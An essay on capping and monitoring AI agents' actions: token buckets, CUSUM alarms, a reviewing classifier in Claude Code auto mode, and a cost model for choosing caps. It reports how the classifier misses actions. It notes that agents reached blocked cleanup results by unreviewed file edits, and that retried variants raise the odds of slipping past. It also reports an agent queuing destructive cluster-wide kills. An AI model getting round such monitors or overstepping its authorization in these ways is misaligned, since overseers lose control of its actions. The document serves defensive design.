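
A single alert leaves gaps. If it goes off only at a burn rate of 36 over an hour, a service can run at 35 without triggering it and use up the month's budget in 20.5 hours. Requiring the problem to last for a set time doesn't fix this. In another of Google's examples, a service fails completely for five minutes in every ten, and an alert that waits for ten minutes of continuous failure never goes off.

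The records company could copy this structure by adding a limit of 1,800 updates in any three days, not counting scheduled runs. Normal use is 1,440 over the same period. Google Cloud similarly advises setting the threshold for a slow alert only a little above the ideal level. A fault that made 70 wrong updates an hour would trip this limit after about seven hours and 500 updates. A fault that replaced the usual 20 updates an hour with 30 wrong ones would take 36 hours to trip it and would spoil 1,080 records, but without the limit it could go on for months. An unscheduled rush could also reach 1,800, so this limit is better as a soft cap that alerts someone to check.

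Unlike an action cap, Google's method counts only failures. It also requires more settings, and Google warns that it works badly at low traffic. In a service with ten requests an hour, one failure uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget and triggers a page. An agent that sends a few emails a week has the same problem, and a plain total would probably suit it better.

### Delaying and slowing before stopping

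The response to an empty bucket matters as much as the bucket's size. If the software delays the extra actions, legitimate work that hits the cap only has to wait. Tarjan reports that Stripe's customers can almost always spread their requests out a little more without harm, even when they process payments in large batches.

Twycross and Williamson used both a delay and a block. Their program let a computer contact any of five recent addresses freely. It queued connections to other addresses and released one address's connections each second. Normal use rarely left more than a handful waiting, so the program blocked all new connections when the queue reached 100. It stopped Nimda, a real worm, in a quarter of a second, after one connection had got out. It took 5.4 seconds to stop a slower test worm that tried 20 connections a second, and five connections got out. In early trials, the researchers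 whose machines ran the program reported no trouble with their networks.

The same design would suit the records agent. With a bucket of 100 and a queue of 100, the fault would fill both in about two minutes. The software would then halt the agent with about 102 wrong updates made and another 100 in the queue. Staff could delete the queued updates before they did any harm.

The method worked well on worms because worms behave very differently from people. A product recall would fill the records agent's queue just as a fault would, and a person would have to review and release the waiting updates. If the person lengthened the queue to hold all 900 corrections, 100 would go through at once and the rest would take about 20 hours, because ordinary work uses 20 of the 60 permissions added each hour. If ordinary work used all 60, the queue would never clear. Wroclawski saw the same danger in networks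 and required equipment to have a way to borrow extra capacity to clear a burst.

Delays can also move a problem elsewhere, because actions that wait at one point may bunch together and exceed a limit at the next. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* notes that traffic can comply with a bucket at one router but not at another. An agent that gets a refusal with no explanation may try again immediately. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, recommends that refusals include a retry time and requires agents to wait before retrying if they don't get one. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler that pauses agents when they are close to a provider's limit.

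A graduated response puts these steps in order. The records company's software might send a warning when the bucket is half empty, delay updates when it is empty and halt the agent when 100 updates are waiting. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar option between allowing and blocking an action. The software pauses the agent and saves its state, and can then give the agent a hint about the rule, ask a person for approval or alert somebody. The agent resumes from where it stopped, so pausing it by mistake doesn't waste the work already done.

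Each stage that involves a person takes up some of that person's attention. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes tracking both the share of actions sent to people and the share wrongly refused. A company that tracked only refusals could reduce them to zero by sending every tripped cap to a reviewer.

### Borrowing spare capacity

Some systems let an agent exceed its usual limit when others aren't using theirs. AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP02 Implement tenant-aware performance isolation and throttling* advises companies whose agent service has many customers to let each customer burst above its baseline when the system is quiet and to enforce strict limits when it is busy. The guidance lists fixed limits that ignore the current load as a common mistake because they leave spare capacity unused.

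That is good advice for sharing computers fairly, but idle capacity is a poor reason to let an agent change more records. Systems are often quietest at night, so a runaway agent would get its largest allowance when nobody is watching.

A company could instead let agents borrow from a shared limit on damage. If ten agents each have a burst allowance of 100 actions, together they can take 1,000 before any refill. Letting one agent borrow up to 300 from the others when they are idle keeps the total at 1,000, but a single faulty agent can then do four times as much damage.

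### Trying out a cap in shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new cap only logs what it would have blocked. Tarjan calls this a "dark launch" and recommends it for every new limiter, so that engineers can check whether those blocks would have been right and adjust the threshold. Wang suggests logging for a week, then enforcing the bucket on one high-risk type of work for a week, and extending it to other types if there are no false trips. For the records agent, a week of logging would probably miss month end, as Cloudflare's seven-day record would.

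Any older cap should stay on during the test. There may be no faults in that time, so the log is more useful for finding false trips than missed runaways. The company should therefore replay past faults as well.

Someone still has to decide which logged trips were false, and the people who wrote the rules may not be the best judges. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) tested a system that allows an agent's request, denies it or sends it to a person. Two people with relevant expertise independently judged 150 invented cases, and both would have allowed the same 80. The system sent 30 of those 80 to a person, although it let through nothing the reviewers would have stopped. The developers' draft answers had been too strict in the same way on 30 cases. The test covered rules for individual requests, not caps, but engineers who review a cap's log could make the same error, so the staff who rely on the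 agent's updates should check the log too.

### Emergency limits that stayed too long

A cap that was right when a company set it can later cause false trips. In January 2026, GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* described how this had happened on the company's own website. People browsing normally, sometimes just following a link from another service, had complained on social media about "too many requests" errors.

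GitHub's engineers traced the errors to rules that the company had added during past attacks and never removed. The rules blocked every request that both matched technical patterns strongly associated with abuse and failed checks specific to GitHub. Only 0.5% to 0.9% of the requests that matched the patterns also failed the checks. In the hour before the clean-up, the rules wrongly blocked 3 to 4 of every 100,000 requests to the site.

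GitHub called even that tiny share unacceptable. A false-trip rate averaged across all traffic can look harmless even when the same users hit the limit repeatedly, as the records agent would at every month end under a tight cap.

The engineers also had trouble finding the cause, because GitHub's several layers of protection each use a different log format. They had to work backward from the times in users' complaints. A company whose agent is subject to several caps should record which one tripped.

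GitHub compared what each rule was currently blocking with what it was meant to block, and removed the rules that no longer served a purpose. It is now making emergency rules temporary by default, so that keeping one requires a deliberate, documented decision. GitHub's rules protected a website from outsiders and relied on more than a count, so the case doesn't show that tight caps on agents are a mistake. But emergency caps on agents should also be temporary by default. If the records company cuts the burst allowance to 20 after a fault, it should set a date for the allowance to return to 100 unless somebody decides otherwise.

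## The case for judging each action instead of counting

A cap limits how many actions an agent takes without checking whether they are right, so the tight cap on the records agent blocks correct updates at month end and still lets 40 wrong ones through during a fault. Advocates of judging each action would have software compare every new phone number with the form the customer sent in. That check would allow the whole month-end run and block the first wrong update. It would also catch a fault that replaced the usual 20 updates an hour with 20 wrong ones, which no rate cap can do.

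Checks like this work well when software can calculate the right answer. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a program that recalculated the total an agent reported from the tool results the agent had received. The program caught 60% of failed runs without flagging any of 63 healthy ones. It caught 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every tool call the task required. Dubey then restarted each flagged run from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. This rescued 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again.

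Much of what agents do, such as answering complaints or tidying up a code project, can go wrong in ways that no formula covers. Operators therefore need other evidence of trouble, which can come from the agent's recent behavior, a second model that reviews each action, or the agent's own forecast of what the task needs.

### Alarms based on recent behavior

The CUSUM detector, short for "cumulative sum", adds up small excesses until they are too large to ignore. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 as a way to monitor the quality of manufactured goods. For the records agent, the software would update one number every hour:

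$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of updates in hour $t$, $\mu$ is the usual number and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum $S$ starts at zero and can't go below it. The software raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold, $h$.

Suppose $\mu$ = 20, $k$ = 5 and $h$ = 60. In a normal hour the formula subtracts 5, so the sum stays at zero. A slow fault that makes 35 updates an hour adds 35 − 20 − 5 = 10 to the sum every hour. The sum reaches 60 after six hours and passes it in the seventh, when the agent has made between 210 and 245 updates. A cap of 40 an hour would never trip.

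| Updates | Cap of 40 an hour | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 35 an hour, every hour | Never trips | Alarm in the seventh hour |
| 25 an hour, every hour | Never trips | No alarm |
| 80 in one hour, then 20 an hour | Trips at the 40th update | No alarm |
| 2,000 in one hour | Trips at the 40th update | Alarm |

Compared with the cap, the detector is more tolerant of a single busy hour but less tolerant of a busy day. An hour with 80 updates raises the sum to 55, and normal work takes 11 hours to bring it back to zero. A second hour like it that afternoon would set off the alarm. The month-end run would leave the sum at 1,975, which would take more than 16 days to return to zero, so the company should exclude scheduled runs or reset the sum afterward.

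If the software recalculates the sum after every action instead of every hour, this detector is equivalent to a token bucket that holds 60 permissions and gains 25 an hour. The sum is the number of permissions missing from the bucket. CUSUM adds a way to choose the two settings. SAS, a statistics software company, describes choosing $h$ and $k$ by the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm, which should be long when the process is normal and short after a shift. Raising $h$ from 60 to 100 would make false alarms rarer but delay the alarm for the slow fault from the seventh hour to the eleventh.

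CUSUM can also add up things other than actions. Dubey's main monitor uses healthy runs to predict each step's text, the model's uncertainty and details such as which tool the agent calls, and then adds up the prediction errors. In nine sets of tests on live agents with planted faults, it caught 48% to 100% of loops, depending on the set of runs, but only zero to 20% of wrong documents. On a benchmark from another research group, it flagged 51% of runs in which an agent had used more access than it needed, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information. Writing wrong phone numbers at a normal pace is a fault of the second kind, so behavioral monitoring would probably miss it, just as a count would.

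The baseline is as much of a problem here as it is for a tight cap. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and moved it to another, it gave false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and did little better than chance. Recalibrating it on the new model fixed most of these errors, so a company that upgrades its agent's model needs a new baseline.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar problem in long dialogues. A CUSUM rule tuned on one model detected only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on a second model and 1 of 18 on a third, partly because its design prevented an alarm until some turns after the first change. The rule also lacked a clean record of normal behavior in ordinary conversations, because the decline began at the first turn.

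An alarm also shows only that something has changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible sources of drift, including users' requests, the model, its tools and the rules on what it should refuse. A new product that brings in more customers would set off the records agent's alarm just as a fault would, and someone would have to find out which had caused it.

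### Caps that adjust themselves

A company could try to avoid those false alarms by basing the cap on the agent's recent activity. For example, it might set each day's cap at twice the daily average over the previous seven days, so that the cap rises as the business grows.

Suppose a fault makes the agent's activity grow by 10% a day. Each day's total is then about 1.44 times the average of the previous seven days, which stays below the cap. After 30 days the agent is making 1.1³⁰, or about 17, times as many updates as when it started. The records agent would go from 480 updates a day to almost 8,400 without tripping the cap. The same cap would allow growth of up to 21% a day, which multiplies activity by about 300 in a month.

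Freezing the baseline removes the problem. A fixed cap of 960 a day, twice the original average, would trip on the eighth day of 10% daily growth. The CUSUM detector, with $\mu$ held at 20, would raise its alarm early on the fourth day.

But a frozen baseline eventually goes out of date. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues that this conflict is fundamental. Limits have to adapt when agents learn from a changing environment, yet an adversary that changes slowly enough can escape any limit that adapts in the way the paper describes. Ordinary faults can also grow slowly. The company can let the cap adjust up to a fixed maximum that only a person can raise, or it can limit how quickly the cap rises. A cap that rises by at most 5% a month can still grow by about 80% in a year, which is enough for most businesses but far too slow to keep up with the runaway.

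### A second model that reviews each action

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its manual mode, it asks the user before most commands and changes to files. In auto mode, which became the default for many users in August 2026, a second model called the classifier makes most of those decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an action passes through the system:

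1. Reading and searching go ahead without review, and so do actions the user has specifically allowed. Claude Code suspends any allowance broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, which records every change.
3. Other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the classifier. It first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block if in doubt.
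4. If the first answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. If the decision is still to block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a dangerous action. It also leaves out tool results, which may contain hostile instructions. The classifier then decides whether the user authorized this particular action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them.

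Judging each action can stop damage from commands that would barely count toward a cap. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. Claude had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialized chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

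The classifier would be much less useful against the faulty records agent. The company authorized that agent to change phone numbers. The customer's form would reach the agent as a tool result, which the classifier never receives, so the classifier could not tell 100 wrong numbers from 100 right ones. A company could build a reviewer that does receive the form, but would then have to protect the reviewer against hostile text in the forms.

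### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, but because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

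The quick first stage alone would have missed fewer dangerous actions than both stages together (6.6% of the overstepping and 1.8% of the leaks), but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. At those rates, the first stage alone would refuse 170 updates in the month-end run, and both stages together would refuse about eight. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer false blocks, much as a company does when it raises a cap.

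In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested that weakness by giving Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the instructions didn't settle what the agent could change or how much risk it could take. Of the actions that should have been blocked, 81% went through.

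Part of the reason was that auto mode allows edits to files in the project folder without sending them to the classifier, and these edits made up more than a third of the actions that changed something. When the usual command for a cleanup task was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. A counter that covered only commands would also have missed these edits. Even among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 32% of the rest.

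Ji and colleagues chose deliberately ambiguous tasks and say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. But it shows how much a miss rate depends on the work. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and Anthropic reports that the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

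Other reviewing models make different mistakes. Dubey had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge agents' runs, and it caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught every agent that had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those working from corrupted information. On the same runs, the CUSUM monitor caught every case of corruption. This is a good reason to use both, although the monitor did much worse on corrupted content elsewhere.

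### The count inside auto mode

Auto mode also has a count-based stop. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can't change either number. Only blocked actions count, so an agent can take thousands of permitted actions without approaching either limit.

A limit on blocked actions is useful because an agent can keep trying. If each variation on a dangerous command had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and 84% in ten. Stopping the agent after three consecutive blocks prevents most of these repeated attempts.

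The limit of 20 can also stop legitimate work. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach it after about 5,000 reviewed actions on average. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but one misunderstanding about a company's systems can easily produce several. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's setup.

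In Anthropic's original account, an unattended Claude Code run ended when it reached either limit. Under the current documentation, if the run has no way to ask anyone, Claude Code refuses the action but lets the agent continue. This avoids losing a night's work to a few false blocks, but the count no longer stops a runaway agent when a person is least likely to notice it.

### Asking the agent what it needs

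An agent may have information about a task that isn't in any baseline. Before the month-end run, the records agent could read the file of changes and forecast that it will need between 1,900 and 2,100 updates. The company's software could use that forecast to set the cap for that run alone.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models make such forecasts. They had five models attempt four kinds of work: solving box-pushing puzzles, answering research questions, repairing real software and managing a simulated warehouse. The budgets were in tokens for the first three and in money, time and storage space for the warehouse. They replayed each recorded run up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or say the task was impossible within its budget.

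A model's declaration that its task was impossible was a useful signal. Stopping each run at the first such declaration would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because models sometimes completed tasks they had declared impossible. GPT-5.2 Instant had the largest saving and the highest false-alarm rate, at 6.6% of the points checked in successful runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the smallest saving and the lowest rate, at 2.2%. These figures come from replayed logs, and an agent that had to forecast while working would use extra tokens on the forecasts and might behave differently.

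Many failed runs produced no warning. The model that was best at catching its own failures would have stopped 58% of its failed runs, and the worst would have stopped 37%. The warnings that came were often late. On runs that eventually failed, models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth. A runaway agent that recognizes its failure that late has already done most of the damage its cap allows.

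The ranges were less reliable than the declarations. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, on the warehouse task, but the true figure still fell inside its range only half the time. On every kind of work, every model underestimated what it needed more often than it overestimated. A company that set its cap at the top of the agent's range would therefore stop a lot of legitimate work just before the end. For the warehouse's costs, projecting from the average spending so far was often about as accurate as asking the model.

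Better models wouldn't necessarily solve this, since success at the tasks was only weakly related to the quality of the forecasts. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether it could finish a puzzle, which raised its accuracy from 26% to about 90%, but the ranges it gave still missed the true figure about half the time. Models trained on one kind of task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another.

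A forecast also depends on the agent understanding its job. An agent that has misread its instructions might forecast 50,000 updates and then make exactly that many. Comparing the forecast with the number of customers who asked for a change would expose the error. The company can also let forecasts lower the cap by any amount but raise it only up to a fixed maximum.

### Whether a fixed ceiling is still needed

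If software checks every phone number against the customer's form, and the check works, the 10,000th correct update is no more dangerous than the first. Someone who trusts these methods could therefore argue that a ceiling only brings back false trips. But a mistake in the file of forms would make the check pass every wrong number.

A runaway agent's actions also tend to resemble one another, so a reviewer can repeat the same error. Suppose a reviewing model misses 17% of faults and approves every update from those it misses. With no ceiling, the fast fault in the records agent makes 60,000 wrong updates in ten hours each time the reviewer misses it. If the reviewer stops the other 83% before they make any wrong updates, the average is 10,200 wrong updates per fault.

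Placing the large token bucket, with its burst allowance of 2,000, behind the reviewer limits a missed fault to 2,600 wrong updates and lowers the average per fault to about 440. That is close to the 400 that a tight cap of 40 an hour would allow with no reviewer, and the month-end run can still go ahead. With a miss rate of 70%, as in the stress test, the average would be about 1,800, and the tight cap would protect better.

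The count can also trigger the reviewer only when it is needed, because reviewing every step with a second model can cost more than running the agent. The records agent's first 40 updates in an hour could go through unreviewed, and the reviewer would check each one after that. If a product recall then required 900 corrections in an hour, a reviewer with auto mode's false-block rate would wrongly refuse about three of the 860 it checked, whereas the tight cap alone would hold up all 860. The bucket would still limit the total if the reviewer failed.

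## Which costs more: stopping good work or missing a runaway

The right level for an action cap depends on how large legitimate jobs get, how often runaways occur, and how much harm comes from stopping good work or missing a runaway. Researchers have measured the size of legitimate jobs fairly well, at least for coding agents, but the other quantities are still mostly guesswork.

### How uneven legitimate work is

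*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) records 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, over about eight months. The data include 4,265 sessions and 432,510 tool calls. The median session had 25 tool calls, but the 90th percentile was 176 and the 99th was 1,438. A few very long sessions pulled the average up to 101, four times the median.

A company that capped these sessions at the 90th percentile would stop one in ten. To stop only one in a hundred, it would have to raise the cap eightfold. By comparison, the 99th percentile of men's heights is only about 4% above the 90th. Because these sessions vary so much, a cap that allows nearly all legitimate work has to be far above typical use.

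About a quarter of the Codex calls with full timing data were harmless calls to a tool that waits for an earlier command to finish or interrupts it. A company that didn't count such calls could set a lower cap without stopping any more work.

The period that a cap covers matters too. A session can stay open for days while the agent waits for its user, and 1% of these sessions lasted more than 206 hours. Zhu and colleagues also counted the calls that followed each user request, and found a p90 of 30 and a p99 of 113. A cap of 113 calls per request is much tighter than one of 1,438 per session, but it would trip about nine times as often, because each cap stops 1% of the units it covers and the average session had about nine requests. Each stop might be less disruptive, because the user is more likely to be at the keyboard, although a request that reaches 113 calls has probably run long enough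 for the user to have left.

The developers recorded their own work, and other organizations' agents may behave differently. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two weeks of activity on a large commercial platform whose agents do office work and data analysis as well as coding. It counted model requests, not tool calls, and found a p99 of 250 per session. In TraceLab, the p99 for model calls that followed a tool's result was 1,107. A company that based this platform's cap on TraceLab would set it at least four times too high.

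The platform's work was just as lopsided, with 5% of sessions making 56% of the 11.7 million requests. Zheng and colleagues also separated tasks that users started from tasks that began automatically. Both kinds had a median of two requests, but the user-started tasks had a p90 of 12 and a p99 of 39, compared with 5 and 16 for the automatic ones.

This is a good reason to give automatic tasks their own cap. A shared cap of 39 would let a runaway in an automatic task make more than twice as many requests as a cap of 16. A shared cap of 16 would stop between 1% and 10% of the users' tasks. Automatic tasks are also spread more evenly over day and night, so a runaway is more likely to start when nobody is watching. Their one advantage is that many repeat often. A task that runs every half hour produces 500 observations in under 11 days, although a p99 cap on it would trip about once every two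 days.

An agent's token use can vary a lot even between runs of the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight models that each tried 500 real software problems four times. On average, the highest token count among the four runs was about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases runs of the same task differed by a factor of 30. Experts' difficulty ratings predicted token use only weakly. Of the tasks that experts thought would take a person less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A cap for one type of task therefore needs a wide margin, even when the company knows exactly what the task is.

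Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off, while the agents viewed and edited the same files more often as cost increased. Bai and colleagues didn't test a cap, but their result suggests that stopping an unusually long run and starting again would often lose little, because the new attempt would be about as likely to succeed and would probably cost less.

### How a runaway compares

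*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report by Google Cloud's security business. A financial company's agent was investigating discrepancies in the company's accounts when it came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem and made more than 15,000 calls to online services in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the loop, which involved no attacker, also disrupted live transactions.

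The total is about ten times TraceLab's p99, but the two counts use different units. A typical step in TraceLab, in which the model writes a tool call and the tool runs, took about five seconds. At that pace, 15,000 steps would take about 21 hours, so each of the accounting agent's attempts probably triggered many paid calls. Those calls cost up to $3.33 each, while the developers' total model costs came to about 9 cents per tool call.

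A cap of 1,438 on paid calls would have stopped the agent in less than six minutes, after it had spent about $4,800. A cap of 176 would have stopped it in about 42 seconds, after about $590. Either would have prevented most of the loss. The company's normal number of calls isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much legitimate work these caps would have stopped.

An alert based on the bill would have come too late. Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that cloud bills lag about a day behind what agents spend. InfoQ (2026) recommends alerts on the actions themselves, such as starting a server or calling a model.

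Other runaways are much harder to tell from ordinary work. In one of the 63 overruns in Khan's catalog, a Claude Code user reported losing $235 in four days to a fault that made the software compact the conversation repeatedly. In TraceLab, 1% of sessions cost more than $178. The fault averaged $59 a day, so a session cap of $178 might never have tripped.

A count of actions would catch some faults in the catalog better than others. Retry loops and work that fans out to many sub-agents, which make up 38 of the 110 entries in the wider collection, produce more actions. Another 19 entries involve growing conversations or images, which make each call more expensive without adding calls. One of these used up to two million tokens in a single call. The category counts are rough because two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately on the categories.

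Khan also searched 20 popular agent projects, chosen without checking for known overruns, and found likely overruns in 12. But nobody knows how many sessions those projects' users ran without a problem, so even this wider search can't show how often runaways happen.

### The cost of a cap

Suppose a company caps each session at *c* actions. *F*(*c*) is the share of legitimate sessions that need no more than *c*, so 1 − *F*(*c*) is the share that the cap stops. Each false trip costs *C*. A fraction *p* of sessions turn into runaways, and each runaway makes *c* harmful actions before the cap stops it, at a loss of *L* per action. The average cost per session is then:

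$$\text{cost}(c) = (1 - F(c))\,C + p\,L\,c$$

Raising the cap by one action lets through the few sessions that needed exactly one more. If *f*(*c*) is the share of sessions that end at about *c* actions, this saves *f*(*c*) × *C*. It also allows one more harmful action in every runaway, which adds *p* × *L*. The company should keep raising the cap until the saving no longer exceeds the added loss, which happens when:

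$$f(c)\,C = p\,L$$

This cap minimizes losses as long as sessions become rarer as they get longer, which is true well above the median. Below that range, the same equation can give the cap that maximizes losses.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Every false trip costs the same, and so does every harmful action.
- A runaway always reaches the cap, does nothing useful on the way and stops for good when it gets there.
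- Runaways happen independently of each other.
- Future work resembles the record, and the record contains no runaways.

*C* includes the time spent looking into the trip, along with any delay or lost work, and it varies widely between jobs. If the 40-an-hour cap stops the records agent's month-end run and staff have to enter the other 1,960 updates by hand, at two minutes each, the trip adds 65 hours of work. Raising the cap to 2,500 avoids this but lets a fault spoil another 2,460 records, which would take 82 hours to correct at the same speed. The tight cap saves staff time overall only if a fault occurs more than about four times in five months. If the harm from each wrong number is equivalent to ten times the time needed to correct it, the tight cap is worthwhile with one fault a year. If a supervisor can release the month-end run in five minutes, a false trip does almost no harm and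 the tight cap is much easier to justify.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 sessions a day, with the same spread of tool calls as in TraceLab. Suppose also that a false trip costs $40 (half an hour of work at $80 an hour) and that one session in 10,000 becomes a runaway. The company would then average one runaway every ten days.

At the p90 cap of 176, the company has 100 false trips a day, which cost $4,000. At the p99 cap of 1,438, it has ten, which cost $400. If each harmful action costs *L* = $2, runaways cost 0.1 × 176 × $2, or about $35 a day, at the p90 cap and about $288 a day at the p99 cap.

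| Cap | False trips a day | Total daily cost if *L* = $2 | Total daily cost if *L* = $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 176 (p90) | 100 | $4,035 | $4,880 |
| 1,438 (p99) | 10 | $688 | $7,590 |
| None | 0 | $3,000 | $75,000 |

The last row assumes that an uncapped runaway makes 15,000 harmful actions, like the accounting agent's calls, before somebody stops it.

The p90 cap is the worst choice in the table when an action costs $2, worse even than having no cap, but it is the best when an action costs $50. It costs an extra $3,600 a day in false trips and prevents 1,262 more actions in each runaway, or 126.2 a day on average. The two caps cost the same when *L*, the cost of an action, is $3,600 ÷ 126.2, or about $28.50.

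The best cap depends on how much is lost with each runaway call. If the only loss is the model bill, at TraceLab's 9 cents per call, the p99 cap costs $413 a day, nearly all of it from false trips, while no cap costs $135. At the accounting agent's $3.33 per call, the p99 cap costs about $880 a day, compared with $5,000 for no cap and about $4,060 for the p90 cap. The tighter p90 cap makes sense only for actions that do much more harm, such as issuing a refund to the wrong customer.

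A company can set its cap at any percentile, not just these two. To find the cheapest cap, it needs the whole distribution of calls per session, which it can get from its own logs. For illustration, suppose the share of sessions above a cap falls along a smooth curve (a power law) through TraceLab's p90 and p99. When an action costs $2, the cheapest cap is then about 1,760 calls, and the total cost is about $670 a day. At $50 an action, the cheapest cap is about 380 calls, around the 96th percentile. The total is then about $3,620 a day, which is $1,260 less than with the p90 cap and less than half the cost with the p99 cap.

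On this curve, false trips and runaways cost nearly the same amount at the cap with the lowest total cost. As a rough check, if false trips have cost a company ten times as much as runaways over a year, its cap is probably too tight.

At the break-even loss of $28.50, both caps cost about $4,500 a day on average. Most of the p90 cap's cost comes from a steady stream of false trips, and each runaway costs about $5,000. False trips cost little with the p99 cap, but each runaway costs about $41,000, so a small company might sensibly prefer the p90 cap.

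### A hundred false trips for each true one

At the p99 cap, the company has ten false trips a day and one runaway every ten days, or about 100 false trips for each true one. The p90 cap raises that to 1,000. The ratio is (1 − *F*(*c*)) ÷ *p*, so it depends on how long legitimate sessions are and how rare runaways are, but not on how much harm either mistake does.

A high ratio of false trips to true ones doesn't prove that a cap is too tight. When each harmful action costs $50, the cheapest cap is 380 calls. It produces about 430 false trips for each true one, and the company still saves money by accepting them. On the same curve, a company that wanted only one false trip for each true one would need a cap of about 96,000 calls. TraceLab has far too few sessions to show what happens at that level, but a cap near it would have let the accounting agent's loop run to the end.

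A company can improve the ratio by also looking at speed. The average request in TraceLab involved 10.8 tool calls in 4.3 minutes, or about 2.5 a minute, while the accounting agent made at least 250 paid calls a minute. Suppose a cap trips only when a session has passed 176 calls and is making more than 50 a minute. A coding agent that made four calls per step (the 99th percentile) and took a step every five seconds would make 48 a minute, just under the limit. The rule would have caught the accounting agent in under a minute while stopping very few sessions like those in TraceLab. It would miss slow faults, such as the one that cost $235 in four days, and would stop the records agent's month-end run.

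The formula also assumes that a true trip ends the runaway. If a person reviews every trip, they have to recognize one real runaway among 100 or more false alarms.

### When nobody knows how often runaways happen

The runaway rate *p* is the least certain number in the formula. A company that has had no runaways in *n* sessions can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. For 4,265 sessions, as many as in TraceLab, that limit is about one in 1,400. To lower it to one in 10,000, the company in the example would need 30,000 sessions without a runaway, which would take a month. A new model or tool can change the rate, and the company would then have to start counting again.

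It often helps to calculate how frequent runaways would have to be to change the decision. Moving from the p99 cap to the p90 costs the example company $3,600 a day. At $50 an action, the tighter cap saves $63,100 per runaway, so it is worthwhile if runaways occur more often than about once every 17 days. At $2 an action, it saves only $2,524 per runaway, so it is worthwhile only if there is more than one runaway a day. A manager who can't estimate the rate may still be sure that it is below one a day.

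The cheapest cap also changes less than the runaway rate does. On the curve fitted to TraceLab, when runaways are ten times as common, the cheapest cap is about a third as high. If a company chooses a cap of 1,760 for actions that cost $2, and runaways turn out to be ten times as common as it assumed, it will pay about $3,840 a day, compared with $2,240 under the best cap of about 590. That is still far less than the $30,000 a day it would pay with no cap.

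A faulty update that reaches every agent at once could make all 1,000 sessions in a day run away, each with its own allowance. At 1,438 actions per session and $2 per action, the damage would be almost $2.9 million. The company also needs a shared limit across all its agents. They take about 101,000 actions on a normal day, an average of 101 per session, so a shared daily cap of 200,000 would limit the loss to $400,000. A smaller hourly cap would reduce it further.

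### Losses that don't rise in a straight line

In the formula, every harmful action does the same amount of damage. More generally, the cap with the lowest expected loss satisfies *f*(*c*) × *C* = *p* × *D*′(*c*), where *D*(*c*) is the total damage after *c* actions and *D*′(*c*) is the damage done by one more action at that point.

Damage often rises faster than the number of errors. Staff might correct the first 100 wrong phone numbers in an afternoon, but 5,000 could mean missed deliveries and a flood of complaints. In that case, a cap based on the damage from the first few errors would be too high. Damage can also level off. An agent that sends the same customer 500 identical emails has probably done most of the harm by the 50th, so lowering the cap from 500 to 400 would achieve little.

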